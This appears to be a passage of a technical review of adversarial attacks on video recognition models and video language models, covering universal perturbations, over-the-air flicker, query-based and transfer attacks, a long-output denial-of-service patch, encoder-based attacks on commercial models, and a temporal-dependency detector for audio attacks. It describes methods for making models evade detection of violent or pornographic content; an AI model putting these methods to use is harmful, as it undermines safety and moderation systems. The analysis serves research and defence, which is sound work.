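In *SVASTIN*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran both sparse attacks, the Wei attack and DeepSAVA, on a video transformer called MViT. An attack succeeded only if MViT assigned more than 90% confidence to a chosen wrong class. On Kinetics-400, each attack succeeded on all 400 clips. On UCF101, the Wei attack succeeded on 91 of 101 clips and DeepSAVA on all 101.

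This shows that the attacks work on a transformer, but not that changing one frame is enough. Pan and colleagues don't report how many frames were altered, and the structural similarity was only 0.66 to 0.87. They probably averaged it over the clip, in which case a single altered frame could hardly have lowered it that far. Their own attack, which hides the change in fine detail and rapid variation over time, also succeeded on every clip against MViT, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.96. It penalises the ℓ2,1 norm too, but doesn't restrict the change to one frame.

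For video language models, *FMM-Attack* combines the ℓ2,1 norm with a mask that selects the frames with the most optical flow. The paper claims success with changes to less than 20% of the frames. Its main test used Video-ChatGPT, a model from 2023, with full access to its gradients. GPT-3.5 marked the answers from 1 to 5 for agreement with the correct ones:

| Video shown to the model | Average score |
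|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 |
| 20% of frames altered | 2.75 |
| 40% altered | 2.62 |
| 60% altered | 2.22 |
| 80% altered | 2.00 |
| All frames altered | 1.64 |
| Entirely black | 2.50 |

Altering a fifth of the frames did less damage than replacing the whole video with a black screen. Video-ChatGPT averages features over time, so the unaltered frames probably dilute the effect of the altered ones, much as in the averaging network that Wei and colleagues tested.

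Choosing frames by motion also made almost no difference, with scores at most 0.03 points lower than for randomly chosen frames. Motion may be a better guide on action classifiers, since *FeatureFool* (2025) reports that the frames with the most optical flow tend to have larger gradients.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a video language model may also discard the altered frames. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. If a model picks eight of them at random, a single altered frame has a 1 in 30 chance of being picked. An attacker who knows that the model samples at fixed positions can alter one of those frames, but the features of the other seven may still outweigh its own.

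## Can one pattern fool a video model on any clip?

A single pattern can make many action classifiers mislabel most clips. Attacks on live video, like those on live speech, need a universal perturbation computed in advance.

With live video, the attacker also doesn't know at which frame the model's input window begins. C3D, for example, classifies a moving window of 16 frames. If the pattern has the same length, a window may begin at the pattern's seventh frame.

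### Patterns that work at every shift

Li, Neupane and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, found that perturbations designed without regard to this problem don't reach high success rates. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model takes three frames at a time, and an attack succeeds when 0.1·a + 0.2·b + 0.7·c reaches 1, where a, b and c are the perturbation's strengths in those frames. Pattern A has strengths 0, 0 and 1.5, and pattern B has strength 1 in every frame. Both repeat every three frames.

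| Window begins at | Pattern A arrives as | Total | Pattern B arrives as | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0, 0, 1.5 | 1.05 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Frame 2 | 0, 1.5, 0 | 0.30 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Frame 3 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

An attacker who trained only on windows beginning at frame 1 would choose A, because it needs half the total change. Training on all three shifts rules A out. The best pattern for a real network needn't be constant, since the network also responds to differences between frames.

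Li and colleagues train on every cyclic shift. They also want the attack to affect only one chosen action. Their example is a care home where a system watches for falls. If the attack changed every label, the staff might notice strange results, so other actions should keep their correct labels. Writing Roll(δ, o) for the pattern shifted by o frames, and p_y for the probability of the correct label, a simplified version of the objective is:

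minimise the average over o of [ Σ_chosen −log(1 − p_y(x + Roll(δ, o))) + Σ_other −log p_y(x + Roll(δ, o)) ]

The first sum covers clips of the chosen action and falls as the model gets them wrong. The second covers all other clips and falls as the model gets them right.

The team trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a 16-frame perturbation, rather than adjusting the pattern directly. Another step shifts the perturbation, C3D classifies the altered clips, and the gradients pass back to the generator while C3D stays fixed. During the attack, the attacker only has to add the finished pattern to the stream.

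This attack assumes white-box access to the model, access to its training data, and the ability to alter the stream before classification. An attacker with that much control could instead replay an old recording. But nobody knows when a fall will happen, so the replay would have to run for long periods on every camera, and people or weather that don't match the real scene might reveal it.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on UCF101 and on Jester, a set of clips showing 27 hand gestures. On both, C3D misclassified the chosen actions more than 80% of the time and kept relatively high accuracy on the rest. The team also tried adding the same frame of noise to every frame of the video, so shifting the noise would change nothing. This often worked extremely well, but only on some of the videos.

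### Flickering light

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) uses a much simpler pattern. It adds the same three amounts, one each for red, green and blue, to every pixel in a frame, and the amounts change from frame to frame. The I3D model receives 90 frames at a time in this paper, so a pattern for it consists of only 270 numbers.

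Two penalties make the flicker less noticeable, one on large offsets and the other on fast changes between frames and abrupt reversals. On one clip of a juggler, penalising only size gave an average offset of 3.0% of the pixel range, and penalising only fast changes gave 7.5%. Pony and colleagues nevertheless found the larger, smoother flicker less noticeable, perhaps because it looks like ordinary changes in lighting, but they don't report a test with viewers.

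Patterns made for individual Kinetics clips fooled I3D every time, with an average offset of about 1%. A universal pattern needs a much larger offset. The table compares the universal pattern with random flicker, in which each offset is either the lowest or the highest value in that pattern.

| Largest offset allowed | Universal flicker | Random flicker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the range | 26.2% | 12.2% |
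| 10% | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 15% | 78.1% | 34.2% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 48.0% |

Unoptimised flicker would thus have fooled I3D on nearly half of the clips at the highest limit. The same caution applies to transfer. Among three related 18-layer networks, patterns made on one network fooled another on 56% to 75% of clips, but the best random flicker fooled them on 42% to 58%.

When Pony and colleagues trained the universal pattern with random shifts, it fooled I3D on 83.1% of clips. The average offset was 18% of the range, or about 46 steps on the 0–255 scale.

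An attacker can produce the flicker with a lamp, without intercepting the video. Pony and colleagues controlled a coloured LED bulb over Wi-Fi while a camera filmed someone performing actions in the room. They set the bulb to about half brightness so that it could get both brighter and darker, corrected for the camera's colour response, and smoothed the pattern because the bulb couldn't change instantly. However, a bulb can't add the same offset to every pixel, because surfaces reflect its light differently.

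In one version of the test, Pony and colleagues recorded the scene first and optimised a pattern for it. This pattern also worked when the person wore different clothes and stood elsewhere. In an ironing scene, I3D's prediction changed to "drawing" after a delay, since its 90-frame window takes 3.6 seconds to fill at 25 frames per second. Another version used the universal pattern and needed no recording. The team published example videos of both but no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work in a room but doesn't show how often. They acknowledge that people can see the universal flicker, and suggest using it where nobody watches the video or where a viewer wouldn't suspect an attack.

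### Frames added at the end

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, added a few frames reading "thanks for watching" to the end of a clip and perturbed only those frames, reasoning that viewers expect such an ending. In their example, the model labeled a clip BenchPress when the added ending was plain and Surfing when it was perturbed.

One set of added frames, used for all clips, fooled four 3D convolutional models on 97% to 98% of UCF101 clips. The rate was 69.3% on another version of I3D and 47.1% on a recurrent network. That version of I3D was fooled on only 2.3% of clips from HMDB51, a collection with 51 action classes.

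These rates may be too favourable. The paper sets the number of optimisation steps by "the number of testing videos", which suggests that the team may have computed the frames on the same clips it tested them on. In that case, the results wouldn't show that the frames work on new clips.

The noise was also strong on some models. By the paper's formula, the average change against a model called ResNet3D was 1.21, apparently summed over three colour channels that each run from 0 to 1. That is about 40% of each channel's range, which a viewer would probably notice even in a clip's ending. The change was about 8% against P3D, the model on which the attack worked best.

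Chen and colleagues optimised frames on five models and tested them on a sixth, without requiring the same frames to work on every clip. The success rate on the sixth model ranged from 2.0% to 77.6%, although they claim strong transfer between models.

The method suits uploaded videos better than live ones, since a live stream has no end. Adding the ending lengthened the clips from 24 frames to 28, so it made up as much as a seventh of the model's input. An ending added to a ten-second clip would have to last about 1.7 seconds to make up the same share.

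### Patterns made from photographs

Most of the patterns so far required the gradients of a video model. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2023) describes one made using only an image classifier and 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Neighbouring frames of an ordinary video have similar features, and Kim and colleagues designed the pattern to make those features dissimilar.

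They add different frames of the pattern to the same photograph x and treat the results as neighbouring frames of a video. For frame n of the pattern, they minimise:

Σ_k Sim(F(x + η_k), F(x + δ_n)) + Σ_j Sim(F(x + δ_n), F(x + δ_{n+j}))

F gives the image model's features, and Sim is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. The first sum makes the altered photograph unlike the original. Each η_k is random noise, which keeps the pattern from fitting the training photographs too closely. The second sum makes frames one or two places apart unlike each other. The photograph is the same in every frame, so any difference between the frames comes from the pattern.

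The pattern has 32 frames and changes no pixel value by more than 16 steps. Kim and colleagues tested it on six video models they hadn't used to make it:

| Method | Kinetics-400, average success | UCF101, average success |
|---|---|---|
| Only making altered frames unlike the originals | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Full method | 79.3% | 52.0% |

The full method also adds the random noise, so the gain doesn't come entirely from the differences between frames. But in another test, adding the second sum helped much more than using the same amount of computation for extra noise. The higher rates on Kinetics may be partly because the models were weaker there. They classified 71.4% of unaltered Kinetics clips correctly, compared with 90.4% of unaltered UCF101 clips.

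The Kinetics clips had 64 frames, so the pattern ran twice in each. Shifting it by up to eight frames made little difference, although Kim and colleagues, unlike Li's team, hadn't trained it for shifts. Neighbouring frames of the pattern are dissimilar wherever the model's window begins. That dissimilarity might also make the pattern easy to detect by comparing neighbouring frames.

### Forcing very long answers

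The action classifiers in these tests date from 2020 or earlier. *VidDoS*, from March 2026, covers more recent models and describes a universal pattern that makes video language models generate very long answers. The researchers tested three small open models, the newest being Qwen3-VL-4B.

The pattern is a patch, normally 96 by 96 pixels, that replaces part of every frame, usually in the bottom right corner. The attacker uses the model's gradients to train the patch so that the model is likely to output a long, repetitive text. Extra penalties make the model less likely to start with "yes" or "no" or to output its end token early.

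The table compares the stated increases with the paper's token counts. The questions called for short answers, and the researchers stopped generation at 512 tokens.

| Clips | Model | Tokens, no attack | Tokens, with patch | Ratio of these averages | Ratio stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDDX (driving) | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 28.4 | 333.5 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| BDDX | Qwen3-VL | 2.0 | 394.6 | 197.3 | 197.3 |
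| BDDX | Video-LLaVA | 2.0 | 411.5 | 205.7 | 205.7 |
| VideoSimpleQA (general) | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 89.4 | 352.2 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| VideoSimpleQA | Qwen3-VL | 29.0 | 169.6 | 5.9 | 30.6 |
| VideoSimpleQA | Video-LLaVA | 30.7 | 462.6 | 15.1 | 17.9 |
| D²-City (driving) | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 3.0 | 163.8 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| D²-City | Qwen3-VL | 2.0 | 254.8 | 127.4 | 127.4 |
| D²-City | Video-LLaVA | 2.0 | 233.6 | 116.8 | 116.8 |

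Four of the nine ratios don't match. The researchers probably averaged the ratios of individual clips, which gives short answers a large influence. For example, if answers of 2 and 100 tokens both grow to 400, the ratios are 200 and 4, which average 102, but the total length grows only about eightfold. The headline ratio of 205 is correct for Video-LLaVA on BDDX, but it depends on a normal answer of two tokens.

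The paper also claims that the attack increases response time more than 15 times, but this figure appears to be an increase in seconds mistaken for a ratio. On BDDX, Qwen3-VL's response time rose by 15.4 seconds, from 0.16 to 15.57, which is a factor of 97. Across the nine tests, the factor ranged from about 4 to 97. The paper also reports inconsistent token counts for Qwen3-VL on BDDX, with averages of 394.6, 172.6 and 487.3 in different experiments and no explanation for the differences.

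The patch is a visible block, although the researchers call it inconspicuous. When they used faint noise instead, Qwen3-VL's answers stayed at two tokens. The patch is also less universal than the title suggests. One trained on BDDX made LLaVA-NeXT-Video write 487 tokens on other driving clips, but only 63 on VideoSimpleQA, fewer than the 89 it writes there without an attack. The researchers don't report testing a patch on any model other than the one it was made on.

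VidDoS delays the answer and uses up computing power, whether or not the answer is correct, whereas a misclassification attack produces a wrong answer on time. The delays add up in a system that handles one request at a time. If a request arrives every 2 seconds and each answer takes 10 seconds to produce, the first three answers are ready 10, 18 and 26 seconds after their requests. The researchers compare such delays with the 2.72 seconds a driver needs to take over a car. An operator who expects "yes" or "no" could limit answers to a few tokens, but those tokens might not contain a usable answer.

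### How the patterns compare

| Pattern | What a viewer might notice | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise trained on every shift | Little, according to Li and colleagues | Gradients, training data, control of the stream | Over 80% of the chosen action misclassified |
| Universal flicker trained with shifts | Obvious colour changes | Gradients, and a lamp or control of the video | 83.1% on I3D |
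| Added ending | An ending with noise | Gradients, and permission to add frames | 47% to 98% on UCF101, perhaps not on new clips |
| Pattern from photographs | Noise of up to 16 steps in every frame | An image model and control of the video | 52% on UCF101, 79% on Kinetics |
| VidDoS patch | A block in the corner | Gradients and control of the video | Average answers of 164 to 463 tokens |

An attacker needs the least knowledge of the target to make Kim and colleagues' pattern. With a limit of about 6% of the pixel range, it also fooled more Kinetics clips on average than the universal flicker did on I3D with a limit of 10%. The comparison is rough because the tests used different models, but varying the pattern within each frame probably gives an attacker much more freedom than using a uniform colour. The flicker, however, is the only one of these patterns that its designers tested through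 a real camera, and the only one that doesn't require altering the video file or stream.

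## How can a video model be fooled without access to its insides?

An attacker can query the model and adjust the clip according to its outputs, or create the perturbation on another model and rely on it transferring to the target. Querying is a bigger problem for video than for sound because a video clip contains so many values. A common input for C3D is 16 colour frames of 112 by 112 pixels, which contain 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values.

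If the attacker estimated the gradient one value at a time, as Taori and colleagues did with audio samples, a single step would take over 600,000 queries, or about an hour and 40 minutes at 100 queries per second, and an attack needs many steps. Attackers therefore change all the values at once in a random direction u and measure how the model's score s responds:

estimated gradient = average over u of u·[ s(x + βu) − s(x) ] / β

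Here β is a small number. Each direction requires only one query, but most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With n directions and d values, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(n/d), as long as n is much smaller than d. For 20 directions and 602,112 values, that is 0.006, where 1 is perfect agreement. The attacker can improve the estimate by making more queries or by searching over fewer values.

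### Searching over fewer numbers

V-BAD, which Linxi Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts with a perturbation made on image models. The attacker has full access to those models, so this step requires no queries to the video model. The perturbation is a rough guess, because the image models process each frame separately and were trained for a different task. V-BAD then divides it into patches and uses queries to correct the strength and sign of each patch without changing the pattern inside it. Wang, Sha and Yang (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, describe V-BAD as the first black-box framework for attacking video.

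With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, for example, a 16-frame clip has 3,136 patches, so the attacker searches over 3,136 numbers instead of 602,112. The same 20 random directions give a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with the best correction. But if the image models' pattern within a patch is useless against the video model, changing the pattern's strength won't help much.

Two later methods choose the random directions more carefully. The Motion-Excited Sampler (2020) makes the noise follow the movement in the clip, so that neighbouring frames receive related noise. GEO-TRAP (2021) generates noise for one frame and transforms it geometrically to get the noise for the others. One frame of noise has 37,632 values, but a transformation that can shift, rotate, stretch and skew it needs only six numbers. In a 16-frame clip, the other 15 frames would therefore add 90 numbers instead of 564,480.

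### Choosing frames and regions

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, reduced the search by leaving parts of the clip untouched. (Xingxing Wei, who led the white-box sparse attack of 2018, was one of the team.) They assumed that the attacker gets only the top label and its probability. Their method extends Opt-attack, an attack on image classifiers that works as follows:

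1. Take any clip x̂ that the model assigns to another class. Blending the original x gradually into x̂ must change the label at some point.
2. Find that point by repeatedly halving the range in which it lies. Its distance from x is g(θ), where θ is the direction from x to x̂.
3. Turn θ slightly in 20 random directions, measure g again for each, and use the results to move θ towards a shorter distance.
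4. Repeat step 3, then output x + g(θ)·θ.

This search starts with a changed video that the model already mislabels, then shrinks the change while keeping that wrong label. A success rate of 100% is therefore almost guaranteed, and the number of queries depends on how small the attacker wants the change to be.

Wei and colleagues choose the frames before step 3. They start with the perturbed video x̂, put back one original frame at a time, and query the model. If the label stays wrong with high confidence, the attack probably doesn't need to change that frame. They then restore frames from least to most important to the attack, and keep the result if the label is still wrong and the average change is within a limit. A separate algorithm finds the visually prominent regions, and in untargeted attacks the perturbation may cover only 60% of a frame.

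Choosing both frames and regions reduced the median number of queries for an untargeted attack on C3D with UCF101 from 17,997.5 to 12,940. Choosing frames alone reduced it only to 16,292, so most of the reduction came from choosing regions. Against LRCN, a recurrent network, choosing frames alone increased the number from 12,359.5 to 14,713.5, while choosing both reduced it to 8,421.5. The paper claims reductions of more than 28% for both models on both datasets, but its figures for C3D on HMDB51 give 26.8%.

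Targeted attacks need far more queries. The median for C3D on UCF101 was 207,944.5 with Opt-attack and 167,217 with both restrictions. Restricting only the frames raised it to 313,229, because selecting them used about 40% of the queries. Wei and colleagues also point out that the prominent regions of the original clip may matter little for the target class. The average change on UCF101 was larger with both restrictions than with Opt-attack.

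### Learning which frames to drop

Wang and colleagues trained a network to choose the frames. It receives the difference between x̂ and x and selects a frame to restore. Its reward is 1 if the label stays wrong, 0 if the correct label returns, and −1 if it selects a frame it has already restored. After training on many clips, it can choose frames for a new clip without first testing each frame.

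They also replaced Opt-attack with Sign-OPT, which needs fewer queries per direction. If measuring g takes ten queries, 20 directions take 200. Sign-OPT instead tries each new direction once, at the distance where the label changed before. If the label is wrong there, the boundary is closer in the new direction, and otherwise it is farther away. This gives only the sign of the change, but 20 directions now take 20 queries. (The paper's formula has the two signs the wrong way round, which would lead the search away from the boundary.)

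The table shows untargeted attacks on C3D with clips from UCF101. Its last five rows come from *FeatureFool*, which compares its own attack with four others that put visible marks on the video.

| Attack | Tested by | Queries per clip | Success | Size or type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-attack | Wei and colleagues | 17,997.5 (median) | 100% | 4.25 on average |
| Chosen frames and regions | Wei and colleagues | 12,940 (median) | 100% | 3.03 |
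| Opt-attack | Wang and colleagues | 54,313.7 (mean) | 100% | 3.88 |
| Chosen frames and regions | Wang and colleagues | 49,648.8 (mean) | 100% | 3.84 |
| Sign-OPT | Wang and colleagues | 13,305.7 (mean) | 100% | 2.91 |
| Learned choice of frames, with Sign-OPT | Wang and colleagues | 4,172.9 (mean), plus training | 100% | 2.43 |
| PatchAttack | *FeatureFool* | 6,523.7 | 68% | Coloured patches |
| BSC | *FeatureFool* | 3,968.4 | 72% | Transparent scrolling comments |
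| Adv-watermark | *FeatureFool* | 668.4 | 58% | Transparent watermark |
| Sparse-RS | *FeatureFool* | 1 | 62% | Patches found by random search |
| FeatureFool | *FeatureFool* | 0 | 70% | Faint pattern in every frame |

The sizes are mean absolute perturbations over the whole clip, apparently on the 0–255 scale. Wang and colleagues ran each attack until this mean fell to 3 or the attack reached 1,000 steps. On some clips, Opt-attack and the frame-and-region attack ran all 1,000 steps without getting the mean down to 3, which probably explains much of the difference between the two teams' figures. Means are also more sensitive than medians to a few clips that need very many queries.

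In Wang and colleagues' tests, replacing Opt-attack with Sign-OPT cut the number of queries by a factor of four, and choosing frames and regions cut it by another factor of three. The second reduction was much smaller on HMDB51, where attacking C3D took 4,273.7 queries with Sign-OPT alone and 2,636.6 with the full method.

These figures leave out the queries used to train the network, which averaged 17,600.5 for untargeted attacks. Wang and colleagues estimate that the queries saved over at most ten attacks offset the training. Compared with Sign-OPT, the savings offset it after about two clips for C3D on UCF101 and 11 on HMDB51. An attacker interested in a single clip would do better without the training.

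### Attacks without queries

Even a few thousand queries may be too many if the provider charges for them, limits them or watches for suspicious patterns. Transfer avoids them entirely. An early example is I2V, short for "image to video", which Zhipeng Wei and others developed in 2022. It alters each frame until an image model's features for it no longer resemble those of the original, then gives the clip to a video model. The attacker needs neither a video model nor any queries. (Kim and colleagues later extended the idea to a universal pattern.)

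*FeatureFool*, from October 2025, creates a perturbation without optimising it. The attacker takes any clip and finds the frame with the most optical flow. They then run the clip through a video classifier such as C3D and use guided backpropagation to find which pixels in that frame raise the score of the clip's class. This produces a picture that emphasises the details the classifier relies on. The attacker adds a faint copy of the picture to every frame of the clip to be disguised, so the perturbation reaches even a model that samples only some frames.

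In tests on 100 clips from each of three datasets, the attack fooled C3D and I3D on 70% to 74% of clips when the picture came from a classifier with the same architecture and training data as the target. The attacker needed no queries but knew a good deal about the target. The success rate was 64% to 68% when the picture came from the other architecture, and 64% to 70% when it came from the same architecture trained on different data.

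A stronger picture fools the model much more often. The success rate was 19% to 30% at a quarter of the standard strength and 95% to 97% at two and a half times the standard, but the higher strength badly degraded the video. At the standard strength, the reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of 8 to 10 steps per pixel value. *FeatureFool* calls this barely perceptible, based on quality scores and example images. It compares its picture with two other kinds of attention map, but a random pattern of equal strength would be a more useful control. Random flicker fooled I3D on nearly half the clips at the highest limit that Pony and colleagues tried.

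*FeatureFool* also tested two video language models, VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video, on 60 altered clips of violence, crime or pornography. The models failed to identify such material 70% to 77.5% of the time when asked whether a clip contained it. The paper doesn't give their failure rate on unaltered clips, but it was probably low, because the weakest of the other attacks caused failures on only 10% to 15%. Some of the comparison figures look unreliable, such as PatchAttack's 44% rate on the 20 pornographic clips, which would mean 8.8 clips.

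### Attacking the encoder that many models share

Developers of video systems, like those of speech recognisers, often build on a public model. They take a video foundation model, which is a general encoder trained on large datasets, and add parts for their own task. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the public encoder to attack such systems. The attacker doesn't need to know the task or its training data, and sends no queries to the system.

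Some developers leave the encoder's parameters as they are, so a perturbation that disrupts the public copy has the same effect on the encoder in their system. Others fine-tune it, which changes its gradients, and a perturbation fitted closely to the public copy may then work less well. Lu and colleagues try to avoid this by maximising three quantities at once. With z_t for the encoder's features of frame t in the original clip and z′_t for those in the altered one, they are:

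- the sum of absolute differences between the original and altered features
- a contrastive loss, which is high when z′_t resembles the features of other frames more than it resembles z_t
- the average of 1 − cos(z′_t, z′_{t+1}), which is high when neighbouring frames have dissimilar features

In one direction, the contrastive loss for frame t is

−log [ exp(z_t·z′_t/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_t·z′_j/τ) ]

where τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Take two frames and set τ to 1. If the first frame has a similarity of 1 to its own altered version and 0 to that of the second frame, the loss is 0.31. If the attack swaps these similarities, the loss rises to 1.31. Lu and colleagues average this with a second loss that exchanges the roles of original and altered features. They describe the combined loss as aligning the two versions of a frame, but maximising it drives them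 apart.

Their main test was temporal action detection, in which a model finds the actions in a long video and marks when each begins and ends. AdaTAD, a detector that fine-tunes an encoder called VideoMAE, scored 53.17% on the THUMOS14 dataset before the attack and 3.05% after it. The score is mean average precision, which counts a detection as correct only if its label is right and its time span overlaps the true one enough. The attacker used the public VideoMAE and changed no pixel value by more than 8 steps.

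An ordinary gradient attack on VideoMAE had already reduced AdaTAD's score to 21.08%, and the best earlier method reduced it to 14.17%. Sharing the encoder thus does most of the harm. The contrastive loss accounts for most of the further improvement. Across four detectors, adding it to the gradient attack lowered the average score from 10.98% to 4.00%, while adding only the loss on neighbouring frames lowered it to 9.90%. With both, the average was 3.32%. (Dropping frames, smoothing the video and similar processing raised AdaTAD's score under a slightly different version of the attack from 4.07% to 24.7%.)

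For language models, Lu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and counted how many correct answers the attack changed. The following results are for SEEDBench's action recognition questions, with the perturbation made on SigLIP, a public image encoder:

| Attacked model | Largest change per pixel value | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 8 steps | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 steps | 48.8% |
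| GPT-5 mini | 16 steps | 33.3% |

The attack on LLaVA-NeXT used SigLIP, a public encoder. Google and OpenAI don't disclose their models' encoders, so the results on those two models are stronger evidence that the attack transfers between different models. Those results come from at most 100 clips, and the paper gives no rate for random noise or a simpler attack on the same two models.

The new method was sometimes only slightly better than a simple one. On LLaVA-NeXT, the full method changed an average of 61.39% of correct answers across three SEEDBench tasks. A standard gradient attack with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changed 59.05%. So although the commercial results show that two models from 2025 were vulnerable, an attacker may not have needed the new losses to fool them.

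### When the output is a description

A model that describes a scene can word the same thing in many ways, whereas a multiple-choice question has one correct answer. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, from 2026, presents an attack on models that describe driving videos. The attack selects 60 frames that match automatically written captions, perturbs the objects in them using TCL, a public model that links images and text, and then perturbs moving regions using the video encoder LanguageBind. The attacker does not query the target models before giving them the finished video.

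An attack counts as successful if the description after it shares too few words with the description before it. With A and B for the two sets of words, the measure is

overlap = number of words in both A and B / number of words in A or B

and the attack succeeds if the overlap is below 0.5. Two descriptions with equally many different words must share at least two thirds of them to count as unchanged.

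| Attacked model | BDD100K, objects only | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, objects only | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71% | 57.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

The results cover 800 videos from BDD100K and 85 scenes from nuScenes. Dolphins, a model fine-tuned for driving, was the least affected by the full attack, and the second stage made no difference to it on BDD100K.

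Word overlap can be wrong in both directions. "The car stops at a red light" and "At the red signal the vehicle halts" share three of their ten distinct words, an overlap of 0.3, so the attack counts as successful although the meaning is the same. If "red" becomes "green" in the first sentence, the overlap is 0.75 and the attack counts as a failure, although this change is more dangerous.

One attack that the paper counts as a success is hard to interpret. Before the attack, Dolphins describes a car that moves forward and then stops. Afterwards, it describes a car driving forward along the road. The overlap between the two descriptions is 0.27. The second description leaves out the stop, which could matter to a driving system, but much of the difference is in wording.

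A model may also word its answer differently each time it describes the same video. The researchers gave each model the original once and the altered version once, with the same question, and attributed the difference to the perturbation. Describing the original twice would have shown how often the overlap falls below 0.5 without an attack. The paper's weakest comparison attack, a single gradient step, gives a rough upper limit on that frequency, since its success rate includes any such variation. It was counted as successful on 25.2% of videos with Video-LLaVA, 35.4% with Qwen2.5-VL and 18.1% with Dolphins. The full attack clearly changes the descriptions more often, but these rates don't show whether a description became false or was only reworded.

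The perturbation is also fairly strong. The first stage may change a pixel value by up to 32 steps, four times the limit in the AdaTAD test. After both stages, the structural similarity was 0.82 on BDD100K and 0.79 on nuScenes. The paper calls the changes imperceptible based on these scores, not on a test with viewers.

Other papers, such as *FMM-Attack*, use a language model to grade the answers. The grader can recognise a paraphrase, but its own mistakes affect the results. For driving, a more direct test would ask fixed questions, such as whether the light is red or someone is crossing, and count only the questions that the model answers correctly every time on the original video.

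## Does cutting a recording short expose an attack?

Transcribing part of a recording separately exposes most targeted attacks if the attacker hasn't prepared for this test. An attacker who has prepared can pass it by adding only slightly more noise.

The test uses temporal dependency, the agreement between the transcript of a part and the matching stretch of the full transcript. Ordinary speech usually has it, but nothing in the loss that Carlini and Wagner minimise rewards it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, built a detector on this difference. With k for the share of the recording to keep, it works as follows:

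1. Transcribe the first part k of the recording.
2. Transcribe the whole recording.
3. Trim the second transcript to the length of the first.
4. Calculate the word error rate between the two.
5. Raise an alarm if the error rate is above a threshold.

The operator doesn't have to retrain the recogniser. The cost is a second, shorter transcription.

In one of the paper's examples, DeepSpeech transcribes an ordinary clip as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". The shorter transcript has six words, so the detector compares it with the first six words of the full transcript. Only the last word differs, so the error rate is 1/6, or 17%. DeepSpeech transcribes an altered clip as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment" and its first half as "he goes cancer". All three words differ from "hey google please", so the error rate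 is 3/3, or 100%. Any threshold between 17% and 100% separates these two clips.

Yang and colleagues tried two other ways to compare the transcripts. The character error rate counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, so a word cut off in the middle adds less to the error. With spaces left out, the rate is 1/22, or 5%, for the ordinary clip and 8/12, or 67%, for the altered one. The other measure is the longest common prefix, which is the length of text the two transcripts share before they first differ.

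### The first results

The team used 50 clips from LibriSpeech and 50 from Common Voice, with an average length of about four seconds in each collection. They altered the clips with Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, using a short, a medium and a long target sentence. With the cut at one half, the detector reached the following AUCs:

| Method | Common Voice | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 0.936 | 0.930 |
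| Character error rate | 0.916 | 0.933 |
| Longest common prefix | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Classifier trained on altered and ordinary clips | 0.712 | 0.645 |

The classifier in the last row is a small recurrent network that the team trained as a baseline. Simply comparing transcripts worked much better, even though it requires no training.

Keeping more of the recording made little difference. On LibriSpeech, the AUC for word errors was between 0.930 and 0.955 for five cuts that kept from 1/2 to 5/6 of the recording. With 50 clips of each kind, an AUC of 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.03, so chance could explain this variation.

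The detector also flagged every CommanderSong example that the team tested on the Kaldi recogniser. This result is less informative than the AUCs because the paper gives no false positive rate for it. If any difference between the transcripts counted as an inconsistency, the detector would also have flagged the ordinary clip about the rats.

Yang and colleagues left out the one-second spoken commands that Alzantot's team had attacked, because a single short word has no obvious temporal dependency. Half of "stop" isn't a word, but a network that sorts clips into a few commands still has to give it one of those labels. Even with a full recogniser, a one-word transcript is either right or completely wrong, so the error rate would provide little information.

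### Three attacks by the detector's designers

Yang and colleagues then designed adaptive attacks that use knowledge of the cut. In the segment attack, they perturbed only the part of the recording that the detector keeps, hoping it would produce the same text on its own as within the full recording.

This attack produced its target phrase on 2% of clips. In a typical failure, the target was "this is an adversarial example" and DeepSpeech transcribed the clip as "this is an adversarial losin ver". The ending comes from the speaker's words "lost in reverie" in the second half of the clip, which the attacker could neither change nor silence.

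The concatenation attack altered the two parts of a recording separately and then joined them. One version gave each part its share of the target phrase. Another put the whole phrase in the first part and silenced the second. Both worked on the separate parts but failed after the parts were joined. For example, one pair of parts was transcribed as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but the joined recording was transcribed as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift", which is mostly the speaker's own words.

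The team took this failure as evidence of how much temporal dependency matters in audio. A simpler explanation is that the optimisation never included the joined recording, so the attacker had no reason to expect it to work.

The combination attack does include it. The attacker adds up the losses for the whole recording and for the part:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·[ L(f(x + δ), t) + L(f((x + δ)_k), t_k) ]

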